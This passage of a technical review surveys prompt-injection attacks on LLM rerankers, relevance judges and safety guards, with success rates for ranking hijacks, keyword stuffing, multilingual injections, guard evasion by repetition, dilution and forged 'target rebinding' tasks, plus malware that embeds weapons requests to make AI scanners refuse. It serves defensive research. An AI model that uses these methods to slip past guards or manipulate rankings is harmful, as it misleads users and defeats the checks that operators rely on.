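| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
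| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid output |

Most of these figures are close to the original ones. The exception is task hijacking in listwise ranking, which the table omits. An error in the original instruction made many outputs unusable, and both papers exclude these from the count, so a 95% success rate for Gemma-3-27B came from only 256 trials. Yin and colleagues corrected the instruction after contacting the original team, but then dropped the case from further analysis because the new wording no longer matched the other schemes.

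In pairwise ranking, criteria hijacking almost never worked on two small Qwen models, but task hijacking worked nearly every time. A developer who tested only criteria hijacking would have concluded that these models were safe.

The original paper reported that injected text works equally well at the start or the end of the passage. The replication found the same for most models in pairwise ranking. In setwise ranking, text at the end usually worked better, by roughly 20 percentage points for most Qwen3 models under criteria hijacking and by 10 to 20 points for Gemma-3 under task hijacking.

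### What the attacks do to a page of results

Unlike a success rate, nDCG@10 measures how much worse search results have become. It gives relevant documents less credit the lower they appear. Suppose three equally relevant pages hold the first three places. Their credits are 1/log₂2 = 1, 1/log₂3 ≈ 0.63 and 1/log₂4 = 0.5, which add up to 2.13, the highest total possible. If an irrelevant post takes first place, the three pages move down to places 2 to 4, and their credits add up to 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 1.56. The score is then 1.56 / 2.13, or about 0.73. Five irrelevant posts at the top would reduce it to 0.47, and ten would reduce it to zero.

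Yin and colleagues measured this loss for fifteen models, using setwise ranking on the top 100 passages from BM25, a keyword-matching formula. They injected the text into every irrelevant passage. The average nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29. That average includes two Flan-T5 models, which lost nothing, and Gemma-3-1B, which couldn't rank properly even without an attack. The other twelve models fell from 0.69 to 0.23 on average. BM25's order without reranking scores 0.51, and the attacked rerankers did worse than that in 47 of 48 tests.

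An ordinary attacker could not cause losses of this size because, as the paper acknowledges, the attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A scammer with one forum post can do about as much damage as the single irrelevant post does in the worked example. But the score of 0.73 understates the harm to a customer who calls the fraudulent number at the top of the page.

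Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia entries, than on the web search questions, but they damaged the overall ranking less. Short documents seem easier to exploit because the injected text makes up more of the model's input. DBpedia entries average 50 words. Success rates were lower on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments averaging 292 words.

### Model size and architecture

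Both papers conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable. A likely reason is that they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Attack success rates rise fairly steadily with size in the Gemma-3 family. The pattern is much less regular in the Qwen3 family, where pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded in 75% of trials on the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 3% on the next size up. Strong models also lose more ranking quality partly because a reranker that starts at 0.75 can fall further than one that starts at 0.55.

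In a small test with real web pages, by contrast, the larger model resisted the attack better. Qian and colleagues collected ten Google results for each trending search query they used, took the page the model had ranked last, and added text at the end that redefined relevance. Across eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the page's average rise ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.75 to 2.25 places with Llama-3-70B. Even the largest average rise left the page around fifth or sixth. Web pages are longer than the test passages, which may have diluted the attack, but that would not explain why the larger model did better.

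The trend with size may not extend to newer models either. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing hidden instructions. Simple injections had negligible effects on most frontier models, but older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the frontier models, because wordy injections at the beginning or middle of long papers affected its grades. Grading one document is a different task from ranking several, so these results don't prove that current models are safe rerankers, but they are a reason to test the model in use instead of inferring its vulnerability from its size.

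Architecture made the clearest difference in the replication. Flan-T5 has an encoder, which reads each word of the prompt in light of the words before and after it, and a decoder, which writes the answer. In the other models, each word can draw only on earlier ones. On average, about 3% of attacks succeeded against the two Flan-T5 models, compared with between 8% and 50% against models of similar size. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions keeps the model from giving extra weight to an instruction near the end of the prompt, but they didn't test this. Flan-T5 may instead have had less training in following instructions of this kind.

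A model that resists injected instructions can also still be manipulated in other ways. Raina and colleagues raised the grades Flan-T5-XL gave by a full point or more with four nonsensical words. A developer could reasonably prefer Flan-T5-XL to a chat model for pairwise or setwise ranking, but it couldn't produce a valid listwise ranking with the prompts in this test. Attacks succeeded against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each word, about as often as against an ordinary model of the same size.

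### Passages with no instruction

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, promoted passages without giving the model any instructions. In one method, they made an unrelated passage look relevant by inserting the user's query or its main keywords. In the other, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage so that it would carry a message of the attacker's choice.

Four cross-encoders and similar pointwise rerankers each ranked a manipulated passage among 100 candidates. A random passage with the query added at the start came first in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Repeating the query three times raised this to 16% to 29%, and the passage reached the top five in 43% to 61% of cases. Keyword stuffing is an old trick in search, and it works on these models because relevant passages in their training data tend to share words with the query. An attacker can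 also affect some rerankers' scores by adding words from their prompt template to a passage, such as the label for a relevant document.

The language models that judged relevance, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, had a different weakness. They graded passages from 0 to 3 and almost never gave a high grade to an unrelated passage that contained the query. However, GPT-4o gave the top grade to 53% of relevant passages with a random sentence added at the start, and a grade of at least 2 to 98%. Tamber and Lin count these as successful attacks, but a passage with a stray sentence may still answer the question, so a high grade isn't clearly wrong. The operator still has a problem, because a relevance score can't stop an advertisement or an insult that comes with a good answer. GPT-4o gave the top grade to 41% of passages containing a potentially hateful sentence, compared with 63% of those containing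 a random sentence of similar length.

An attacker can have a language model write a relevant passage instead of finding one. When GPT-4o wrote passages of about 100 words and a random sentence was added at the start, the reranker MonoT5-base ranked them first in 36% of cases, compared with 0.4% for passages taken from the collection. This is probably partly because a passage from the collection has to compete with its own unaltered original.

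*Ranked by Position* (2026) studies attackers who leave the documents' text unchanged and alter only the order in which candidates enter a listwise reranker's prompt. These attacks exploit the models' tendency to favour certain positions. The models whose rankings changed most under ordinary reshuffling were also the most vulnerable, so an operator can check for this risk by reshuffling candidates, without running an attack.

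### Injections in eight languages

A filter that looks for English commands won't recognise the same commands in Thai. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) added instructions or query phrases to passages in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B then judged the passages' relevance. The researchers counted a passage as a false positive if the model rated it more relevant than the human assessors did.

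Without any injection, the false-positive rates were 22% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen3. English instructions raised them to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen3. In the other languages, the effect depended strongly on the judge. Russian instructions raised the rates to 38% for GPT-OSS and 62% for Qwen3, while Swahili instructions lowered the rate for GPT-OSS to 18% and raised it for Qwen3 to 35%. Query phrases had a smaller and steadier effect, with rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 38% for Qwen3 across all eight languages.

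Translation can therefore get an attack past a filter, but it doesn't reliably make the attack stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for an AI agent. Translating English injections into German, Spanish, French or Chinese lowered the success rate for 74% of them, although some weak ones succeeded more often.

Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, which has a language model remove injected text before the judge reads the passage. It reduced the false-positive rate for injected instructions to between 19% and 25% for GPT-OSS and between 28% and 30% for Qwen3, whatever the language. Distracting text that reads like a normal passage was harder to remove, and left Qwen3's rate as high as 35%. The paper overstates the evidence when it concludes that attacks without instructions get past this defence, because most of the filtered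 rates are close to the rates without any attack, which it gives as 19% and 23% in one place and 22% and 26% in another. The filter also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text, and there are no figures for its effect on clean passages, so it may have caused some of the remaining errors.

### How much survives a whole pipeline

Most tests give the hostile passage directly to the target model. In a deployed system, the retriever has to find the passage first, and adding text to a document can change whether the retriever selects it. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed seven attacks through a complete product search system built on Amazon data. A retriever passed ten products to a listwise reranker, the reranker passed the top five to a generator, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator.

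The reranker had originally put the attacked product in tenth place, so without an attack it would never have reached the generator. The table gives averages over a keyword-based retriever and a vector-based one, with 200 queries for each. The last column shows how often the altered product was recommended in runs that skipped retrieval, on the assumption that it was still among the ten.

| Attack | Reaches the reranker | Reaches the generator | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is certain |
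|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction (criteria hijacking) | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Model-written review | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| Model-written reasoning | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| Injection refined by a model over many attempts | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Optimised word sequences (average of three methods) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

Many products altered with the fixed instruction are lost at two stages, retrieval and reranking. About four in ten never reach the reranker, because the added text makes them a poorer match for the query. When retrieval was guaranteed, the reranker promoted 69% of altered products into the top five. If it had promoted those that survived real retrieval at the same rate, 41% of all altered products would have reached the generator, but only 21% did. The new order and mix of candidates must account for this gap. The paper found separately that this reranker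 favours attacks that appear late in its input, so a change of position can affect the result.

Optimiser-generated word sequences failed mainly at the reranker, not at retrieval. Even when retrieval was certain, they rarely led to a recommendation, although the attacker had optimised them against the same Qwen3-8B model. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three methods, RAF, significantly boosts the rank of target items across several models, but in the pipeline it led to a recommendation in 2% of cases. The sequences may have had so little effect on the reranker because the pipeline experiment optimised them to influence the generator's answer.

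Model-written text survived retrieval best because it repeats words from the query in its arguments for the product. The reasoning attack did slightly better with real retrieval than without it because its text mentions the query several times. This repetition is similar to the query insertion that fooled the cross-encoders.

The paper concludes that earlier work overstated the threat, which is fair for fixed instructions in this system. But the fixed instruction included nothing to help it get past the retriever, and an attacker could combine it with a tuned prefix like the one Chang and colleagues used. The pipeline test also used one small model and short product descriptions, without the ratings and sales history that real shops use.

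A cross-encoder reranker filters out only some hostile text. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested passages that an optimiser had adapted to the retriever while keeping their meaning natural. These passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries without a reranker, 73.2% with a small cross-encoder, and 67.3% when the system also combined two kinds of retrieval.

### Defences built for ranking

The attack on candidate order has the most complete remedy. *Ranked by Position* found that reordering the candidates has no effect on a reranker designed to ignore their order. This design does not prevent manipulation through the candidates' text, and the remaining defences have to distinguish such manipulation from ordinary good writing.

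Tamber and Lin trained a classifier to detect inserted queries, keywords and sentences. On web search passages like those in its training data, it missed at most about 1% of the random sentences and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean passages. On scientific articles about COVID-19, it missed 9% of the random sentences. A second classifier, trained on hateful sentences, missed about a quarter of the random ones in web search passages and wrongly flagged 13% of clean passages in a collection of informal financial posts. Similarly, training the reranker itself against one type of attack often fails to protect it against others, though combining several types of training works better (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*).

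The small guard that *Can It Reach the Generator?* adapted to its seven attacks has a similar problem. It detected nearly all of the attacks on new queries, including the model-written reviews and reasoning that standard guards missed. But when about one document in ten was hostile, about 29% of its alarms were false. Hostile documents are probably rarer than that in most collections, so the share of false alarms would be higher.

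Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of editing a page so that AI search tools show it more prominently. Much of it is legitimate, and it uses the same techniques as the model-written attacks. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a reranker, called Shield Reranker, to demote documents rewritten in this way. It is the first part of a two-part defence, GEO Defender. Let s be the original reranker's score and s′ the new one, a an optimised document and b an unoptimised one. Training reduces

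−log σ(β[(s′(b) − s′(a)) − (s(b) − s(a))]),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the new reranker favours b over a by more than the original did. In some training pairs, b is the same document before rewriting, and in others it is a different relevant document. A further term keeps the gap between these two unoptimised documents close to what it was.

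The second part of GEO Defender gives the generator written advice on which sources to trust, drawn from earlier successes and failures. Together, the two parts reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the generator kept 94.1% of its use of harmless evidence. The paper says that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. A reranker can't detect intent, so one that has learned to prefer unoptimised text is likely to demote an honest company's polished returns page.

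*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for persuasion instead. A language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. The overall score is the weighted average of the five. If the highest score, m, is at least 0.65, the system uses 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) whenever that is larger than the average. It flags a candidate with an overall score of 0.55 or above and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. The model scores in steps of 0.1, so the lowest single score that guarantees a flag is 0.8, which gives an overall score of at least 0.59. Text that scores 0.5 on all five devices passes. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and for unusually dense search terms.

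The main test used 1,152 attacks of two types, reviews and reasoning, which were the model-written types that survived the pipeline best. SCI-Defense detected 96.2% of the review attacks and 89.6% of the reasoning attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved an item into the top three. In a smaller test, paraphrasing every candidate before ranking, or cutting each to 500 characters, blocked a similar share. However, these two methods cost 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items their place in the top three, while SCI-Defense displaced only 0.6%. Assuming ten honest candidates per ranking and independent errors, a 1.2% false-positive rate means SCI-Defense would still demote at least one honest item in about one ranking in nine.

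Almost all of this success comes from product listings. On web pages, which are closer to the support assistant's material, SCI-Defense detected only 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of review attacks. Pages about science or law are less openly persuasive than sales copy. A rule that flagged any text over 3,437 characters also caught 87% and 80% of the attacks, with about the same rate of false positives. Yu and colleagues therefore cut the attacks to the length of honest listings. The length rule then failed, but the shorter attacks reached the top three in only 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. With SCI-Defense, the rate was barely lower, at 15% to 19%.

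It also misses most text that gets a document ranked first without making an argument for it. It caught under 1% of listings that claimed to suit every possible user and purpose, 2% of rewrites that repeated keywords, and 22% of prompts that an optimiser had written to look natural. *GEO-Bench* (2026), which compares fifteen ranking manipulation methods under one protocol, similarly concludes that effective manipulation is "detectable but hard to filter".

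SCI-Defense is already in use at TopCited.ai, a company with ties to the paper's team. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the persuasion, and the only other judge in the study came from the same model family. The sellers in the test didn't know about the defence, and it has not yet been fully tested against attackers who do. Those attackers could tone down each persuasive device, or write text aimed at the model that scores the devices, which also reads the listing.

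## Why do guards pass content they were built to block?

If the fraudulent forum post gets through retrieval and reranking, the output guard is the last scorer between it and the customer. Developers also put guards at the input to screen messages, web pages and files before the main model reads them. Some guards are small classifiers trained for one task, and others are language models given a written policy and the text to check against it. Both kinds let harmful text through, but mostly for different reasons.

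### From text to allow or block

An encoder classifier condenses a text into a vector, and a trained output layer uses that vector to compute one score for "malicious" and one for "harmless". As in the yes-or-no reranker, the gap between the two scores determines the probability of "malicious". The software blocks the text if this probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The classifier learned what "malicious" means from its training examples, not from a definition in the input.

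Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, is a typical guard. It detects prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. In the agent set-up that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the software runs it on each new tool response and replaces a flagged response with a short notice.

Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, while the model it protects may accept hundreds of thousands. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround, in which software splits a long text into windows, scores each one, and blocks the whole text if the highest score reaches the threshold.

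A language-model guard gets its definition of harm from the prompt. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents this as the main advantage of Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard. A developer writes the policy as a plain-language question and can change it without retraining the model. The technical paper, *Shieldstral* (2026), reports that the guard compares the scores for "yes" and "no", as Qwen3-Reranker does, and applies a threshold of 0.5. Other guards write their verdicts, such as the one in *DARWIN* (2026), which receives its task, the policy and the user's query in a single message and writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its answer.

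Attacks on encoder classifiers exploit gaps in their training. A language-model guard has such gaps too, but it also has to work out from the prompt which text to grade, and the attacker writes part of that prompt.

A guard that reasons from a written policy isn't always more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on one such guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning guard will assess. In a chain like that, whatever the small classifier misses never reaches the larger guard.

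### Repetition and padding

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six systems that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, including Microsoft's and Meta's, and evaded them with up to 100% success.

Some small guards fail simply because the input is long. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated malicious prompts word for word and checked whether the guards' verdicts changed. It tested nine guards with 22 to 596 million parameters, seven of them encoders, on 100 short prompts. With enough repetition, five guards classified at least one malicious prompt as harmless.

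| Guard | Prompts with a changed verdict | Average length at the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 92% | 4,960 tokens |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 87% | 9,424 tokens |
| Qualifire Sentinel v2 | 39% | 2,599 tokens |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 15% | 2,753 tokens |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa-v3 base | 8% | 5,376 tokens |

Changing a guard's verdict took between 39 and 131 repetitions on average, so a simple check for duplicated text would probably catch this attack. He et al. blame the way some models encode word positions. Beyond 512 tokens, these models group distances into coarse ranges, which makes distant words harder to tell apart. The evidence for this explanation is thin. They infer the encoding schemes from the guards' behaviour, and one guard that never changed its verdict has the same listed architecture, DeBERTa-v2, as the vulnerable Prompt Guard 2.

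Splitting the input into 512-token windows would probably stop the repetition attack too, because each window would contain only a few copies of the prompt. But windows create another weakness, which Zhou and colleagues exploited by spreading malicious instructions thinly through long harmless texts, so that no single window contained enough to be flagged. More than 99% of these texts got past Prompt Guard 2, even when the windows overlapped.

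*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effects of length and dilution. When harmless filler made the input 128 times longer, the guards' detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe text filled the same space, detection fell by only about 18 percentage points. Dilution therefore seems to be the more general problem, while the near-total failure under repetition seems to be a weakness of particular small classifiers. Four of the models tested also gave unusable answers to 6.5% to 39.7% of the longest inputs, and a system that fails open would let all of those inputs through.

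### Grading a harmless passage instead of the request

In an attack that Kanwat calls "target rebinding", forged text imitates the guard's prompt and adds a second grading task, complete with a harmless passage to grade. Kanwat hypothesizes that the guard grades the last complete task in its input. The guard correctly labels the passage harmless, and the software then forwards everything, including the attacker's request.

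The attacker in these tests sees no scores and must keep the request whole and readable, so it can't be disguised. The main experiment used 75 requests that Shieldstral had scored above 0.9, all from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Kanwat fixed the test plan beforehand and compared the full forgery with several partial versions.

| Text added after the harmful request | Requests the guard cleared |
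|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard the request | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| A forged instruction and safety question, with no passage | 0% |
| A harmless passage, with no safety question | 9% |
| A forged safety question and a harmless passage | 100% |
| The same, with a forged instruction as well | 92% |

The filler result shows that extra length at the end wasn't enough. The attack doesn't seem to have worked through persuasion either, since the instruction had no effect by itself and slightly weakened the complete forgery. In a separate test, forged statements that another check had already assessed the content worked on only 6% to 19% of requests.

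If the guard grades the added passage instead of the request, a more harmful passage should make the attack fail. Kanwat tested this with 40 passages and 150 requests. Passages that scored below 0.1 on their own got 98% of the requests past the guard, and passages that scored above 0.9 got none past it. An attacker could use the same effect to get legitimate text blocked. The request still influenced the verdict in a smaller test, where one passage scored 0.03 on its own but had a median score of 0.71 when it followed a harmful request.

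The evidence for rebinding comes mainly from the guard's behaviour. Kanwat also altered the model's internal activations at the forged labels, but this barely changed the verdict, and the experiment did not explain the mechanism.

Keeping the policy secret gave little protection. A forgery with a generic safety question still got 89% of requests past the guard, and the attack worked with all seven label styles tested. Shieldstral's training may contribute to this weakness. Mistral trained it on the same content paired with many different questions, and varied the labels around prompts and responses so that it wouldn't depend on one format. This helps the guard apply new policies, but it may also make it more likely to accept a forged task, though no experiment has tested that link.

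A study of 13 models used as safety judges helps explain why instructions fail where forged tasks succeed. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave the judges safety definitions that differed from what they had learned in training, and the judges mostly kept to their own. On two of three test sets, even worked examples with swapped labels had little effect on accuracy. Such a judge's idea of harm is hard to change with instructions or examples, but target rebinding works without changing it, because the guard applies its usual standard to the wrong text.

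### Results for five guards

Kanwat then tested five guards on harmful items from six public datasets, again counting only the items each guard flagged without an attack. The "fixed in advance" attack imitates each guard's prompt format. The last column shows the most successful forgery with a harmful passage. That forgery should fail if the guard is grading the passage.

| Guard | Where the policy is | Best of 52 attack types | Fixed in advance | Instructions only | Harmful passage |
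|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3B) | Written in the user message | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Written in the system message | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Fixed list of categories | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | Fixed list of categories | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Fixed list of categories | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |

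Every guard failed often, but the attack didn't work the same way on all of them. Rebinding explains the results best for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard. ShieldGemma cleared requests about as often with a harmful passage as with a harmless one (84.3% and 83.3%), so it probably wasn't grading the passage at all, and the extra text disrupted it in some other way.

Text at the end of the input easily changed Llama Guard 3's verdict. Adding harmless text with no forged structure there cleared 41.2% of its flagged items, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Qwen3Guard was more resistant. Generic forged labels cleared at most 18.3% of its flagged items, and only an imitation of its whole task worked reliably. The imitation's length was not the cause, since harmless filler of the same length cleared only 4.7%.

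Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are prompted to judge only the last user turn. If forged text appears to start a new turn, a guard that ignores everything before that text is arguably following its prompt. Kanwat therefore attributes the problem in these two guards partly to a badly specified task. The prompt in *DARWIN* has similar wording, but Kanwat didn't test that guard.

These comparisons can't show which prompt format is safest, because the guards also differ in size and training. Retraining made Shieldstral resist nearly all forgeries of the kinds tested, but it didn't make it resist an attacker who could see its scores.

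### Does it help to put the policy in the system role?

In Kanwat's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard received its policy in a system message and the untrusted content in a user message, and OpenAI had trained it to prioritize system messages. This separation helped against crude attacks, as forgeries with generic labels got only 2% to 13% of flagged items cleared.

The role boundary did not stop the attack that imitated the guard's own message format, which cleared 71.7%. The most successful attack in the table cleared 100%, but it included an instruction, so persuasion may have played a part. A smaller test on 30 requests left out the instruction. A forgery with a harmless passage cleared 93% of those requests, and one with a harmful passage cleared none. The role boundary forces the attacker to imitate the guard's format more closely, but text inside the user message can still look like the start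 of a new task. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests a reason, because it found that a text's style affected the role a model assigned to it.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, a user message tries to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did worse on this test than the general models they were built from. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.512 against 0.639 for its base model, and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 0.728 against 0.780, where higher is better. OpenAI says that more research is needed to explain the decline. OpenAI ran these tests with the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so the scores don't measure how often the guards misclassify content.

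Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the software that reads the guard's verdict. When the content contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned several verdicts. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any verdict reported a violation, and under that rule two types of attack succeeded only 2.9% to 3.5% of the time. If the software had read only the last verdict, they would have succeeded 87.3% to 90.6% of the time. A system designed to read one verdict should block the content if the guard returns several.

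### Harmless documents can change the verdict

A guard can make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking it. For example, the support assistant's output guard might receive the retrieved help pages along with the draft answer, and those pages could affect its verdict even if they are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in three versions of Llama Guard and in two general models prompted to act as guards, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

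The input test added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The passages did not make the queries safer, but the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. 24% of its verdicts changed, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong.

In the output test, the guards judged the same answers with and without the passages, and on average 8.4% of verdicts changed. The answers had no ground-truth labels, so She et al. checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

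Adding a single passage caused much of the instability, and adding more had little further effect on most guards. Random passages also changed verdicts, although relevant ones usually affected output guards somewhat more. On harmless queries that guards tend to block by mistake, most of the changes in the input test were corrections. The passages seem to have pushed the input guards towards "safe", which reduces false positives but makes them miss some harmful requests.

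Obvious remedies helped only slightly. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered the rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents often reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

Alloula and colleagues found that judges were less sensitive to context. When they gave judges short explanations that belonged to other prompts, accuracy didn't fall significantly. The two results are compatible, because the irrelevant context was only a few sentences long and ten of the 13 judges were general-purpose models. An operator can measure the effect by running the guard on the same items with and without retrieved text.

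### What happens after the guard

An attack that gets past the guard does harm only if the main model, or the software around it, acts on it. The probability that the guard passes an attack (G) and the main model carries it out (M) is P(G) × P(M | G). Suppose the guard passes 10% of attacks and the model, without a guard, would carry out 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. If the model carries out every attack the guard misses, 10% succeed.

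McCauley and Schulz (2025) showed in *Same Model, Different Hat* that one injection technique can defeat both a model and a judge built on the same kind of model. Using a different model as the guard helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

An attack on the guard can also make the text less effective against the main model. He et al. tested this with 92 malicious prompts that Prompt Guard 2 had flagged. They repeated, padded or shuffled the prompts, then gave those that passed the guard to two other models. The table shows how many responses they classified as acceptance.

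| Change to the prompt | Passed the guard | Accepted by GPT-4.1 Mini | Accepted by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71 | 44 | 18 |
| Harmless padding | 92 | 30 | 8 |
| Shuffled words | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Padding got every prompt past the guard, but repetition was more effective overall because the main models still understood the request. These counts come from the paper's detailed results. The main-text summary lists 33 successes for repetition against Llama 3.1 8B, but 33 is the number of prompts that the model refused both before and after the change. The 71 prompts that passed are also fewer than the 92% rate for this guard in the earlier table would suggest, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Responses that followed only part of the prompt also count as acceptance, so acceptance doesn't prove harm.

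Shieldstral missed half of the harmful items in the benchmark without any attack, and the attack fixed in advance got 71.7% of the rest past it. In total, about 86% of the harmful items would have reached the next model. Kanwat measured success only at the guard, so the results don't show how many of those requests the next model would have refused.

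## What if the attacker wants the filter to refuse?

Attackers sometimes want a scorer to block harmless content or refuse to judge content at all. For example, a forum post could contain text that makes the support assistant's output guard block every answer that quotes it, so customers with faulty routers get no help. A refusal can also let malware through, if a scanner refuses to analyse a malicious file and the software around it treats a missing verdict as a pass.

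A scanner built on a commercial model can refuse in two ways. The model itself may decline because the input concerns a dangerous subject such as weapons, or a separate safety filter may cut off the response. Anyone who can write the content being scanned can try to trigger either kind of refusal.

### Malware that opens with a weapons request

Shai-Hulud is a worm that has spread since September 2025 through packages of reusable code, which developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). It steals passwords and access tokens from developers who install an infected package, and some versions use them to infect the victims' own packages. According to Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), the group behind the earlier waves published the worm's source code on 12 May 2026, so anyone could be behind the later waves.

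In early June, attackers hijacked 96 versions of packages belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. JFrog (2026), a software security company, analysed that wave and found a related one on PyPI from 6 June. According to SC Media, the PyPI wave is named Hades after labels in the GitHub repositories where the malware stores stolen data. The Hacker News (2026) counts 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first Hades attack. A second attack on 8 June hit at least 29 packages, according to SecurityWeek.

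In some packages, the malicious file began with a long comment, which JavaScript ignores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the attacker used the comment to tell any model reading the file that it had no safety rules, and then to ask for biological and nuclear weapons. The malware itself followed in scrambled form. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis describing this as a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model for the first check. Tools that search for known patterns or watch how a program behaves still work.

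Analysts disagree about the purpose of the text. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, argues that the attacker wanted the scanner to return no verdict. JFrog's technical report, which names four PyPI packages containing such text, describes the text as an attempt to override the safety rules of coding assistants that load project files automatically. Zscaler ThreatLabz quotes another company's finding that the text included a request for a clean verdict. The analysts may have examined different variants. One text could also serve several purposes, because the weapons request may trigger a filter even if the model ignores the instructions.

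### The same file in different set-ups

Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, gave one of these files to several models through chatbots, APIs, the coding agent Claude Code, and Ollama, a program for running models locally.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every set-up tested | Blocked |
| Gemini through its API | Blocked |
| Gemini's chatbot | Completed the analysis and found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Completed the analysis and reported both the planted text and the malware |

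As the blocked models' responses appeared, Cohen saw them point out the suspicious code and the planted text before a filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. Gemini is the clearest comparison because it found the malware through one route and returned no analysis through the other.

Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a filter came before the analysis, not on which model was smarter. They may instead have depended on whether a filter reacted to this particular text, because the services that completed the analysis may have filters too. One firm tested one file at one time, and Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their filters.

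*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports a different result from earlier tests, run in March and April 2026. Guzmán Lorenzo added several kinds of inactive text, including weapons-related strings, to harmless JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed the text as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. It did refuse a file with readable, malware-like functions in all three repeated tests. The June file may have succeeded because it contained a full weapons request, or because Anthropic had changed its models or filters by then.

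Software developers can use induced refusals too. *Acoda* (2026) proposes a way to disguise code to protect it from analysis by language models, partly by making the models refuse. In a pilot with two small coding models, ten code samples and three attempts at each sample, each model refused in some, but fewer than half, of its 30 responses.

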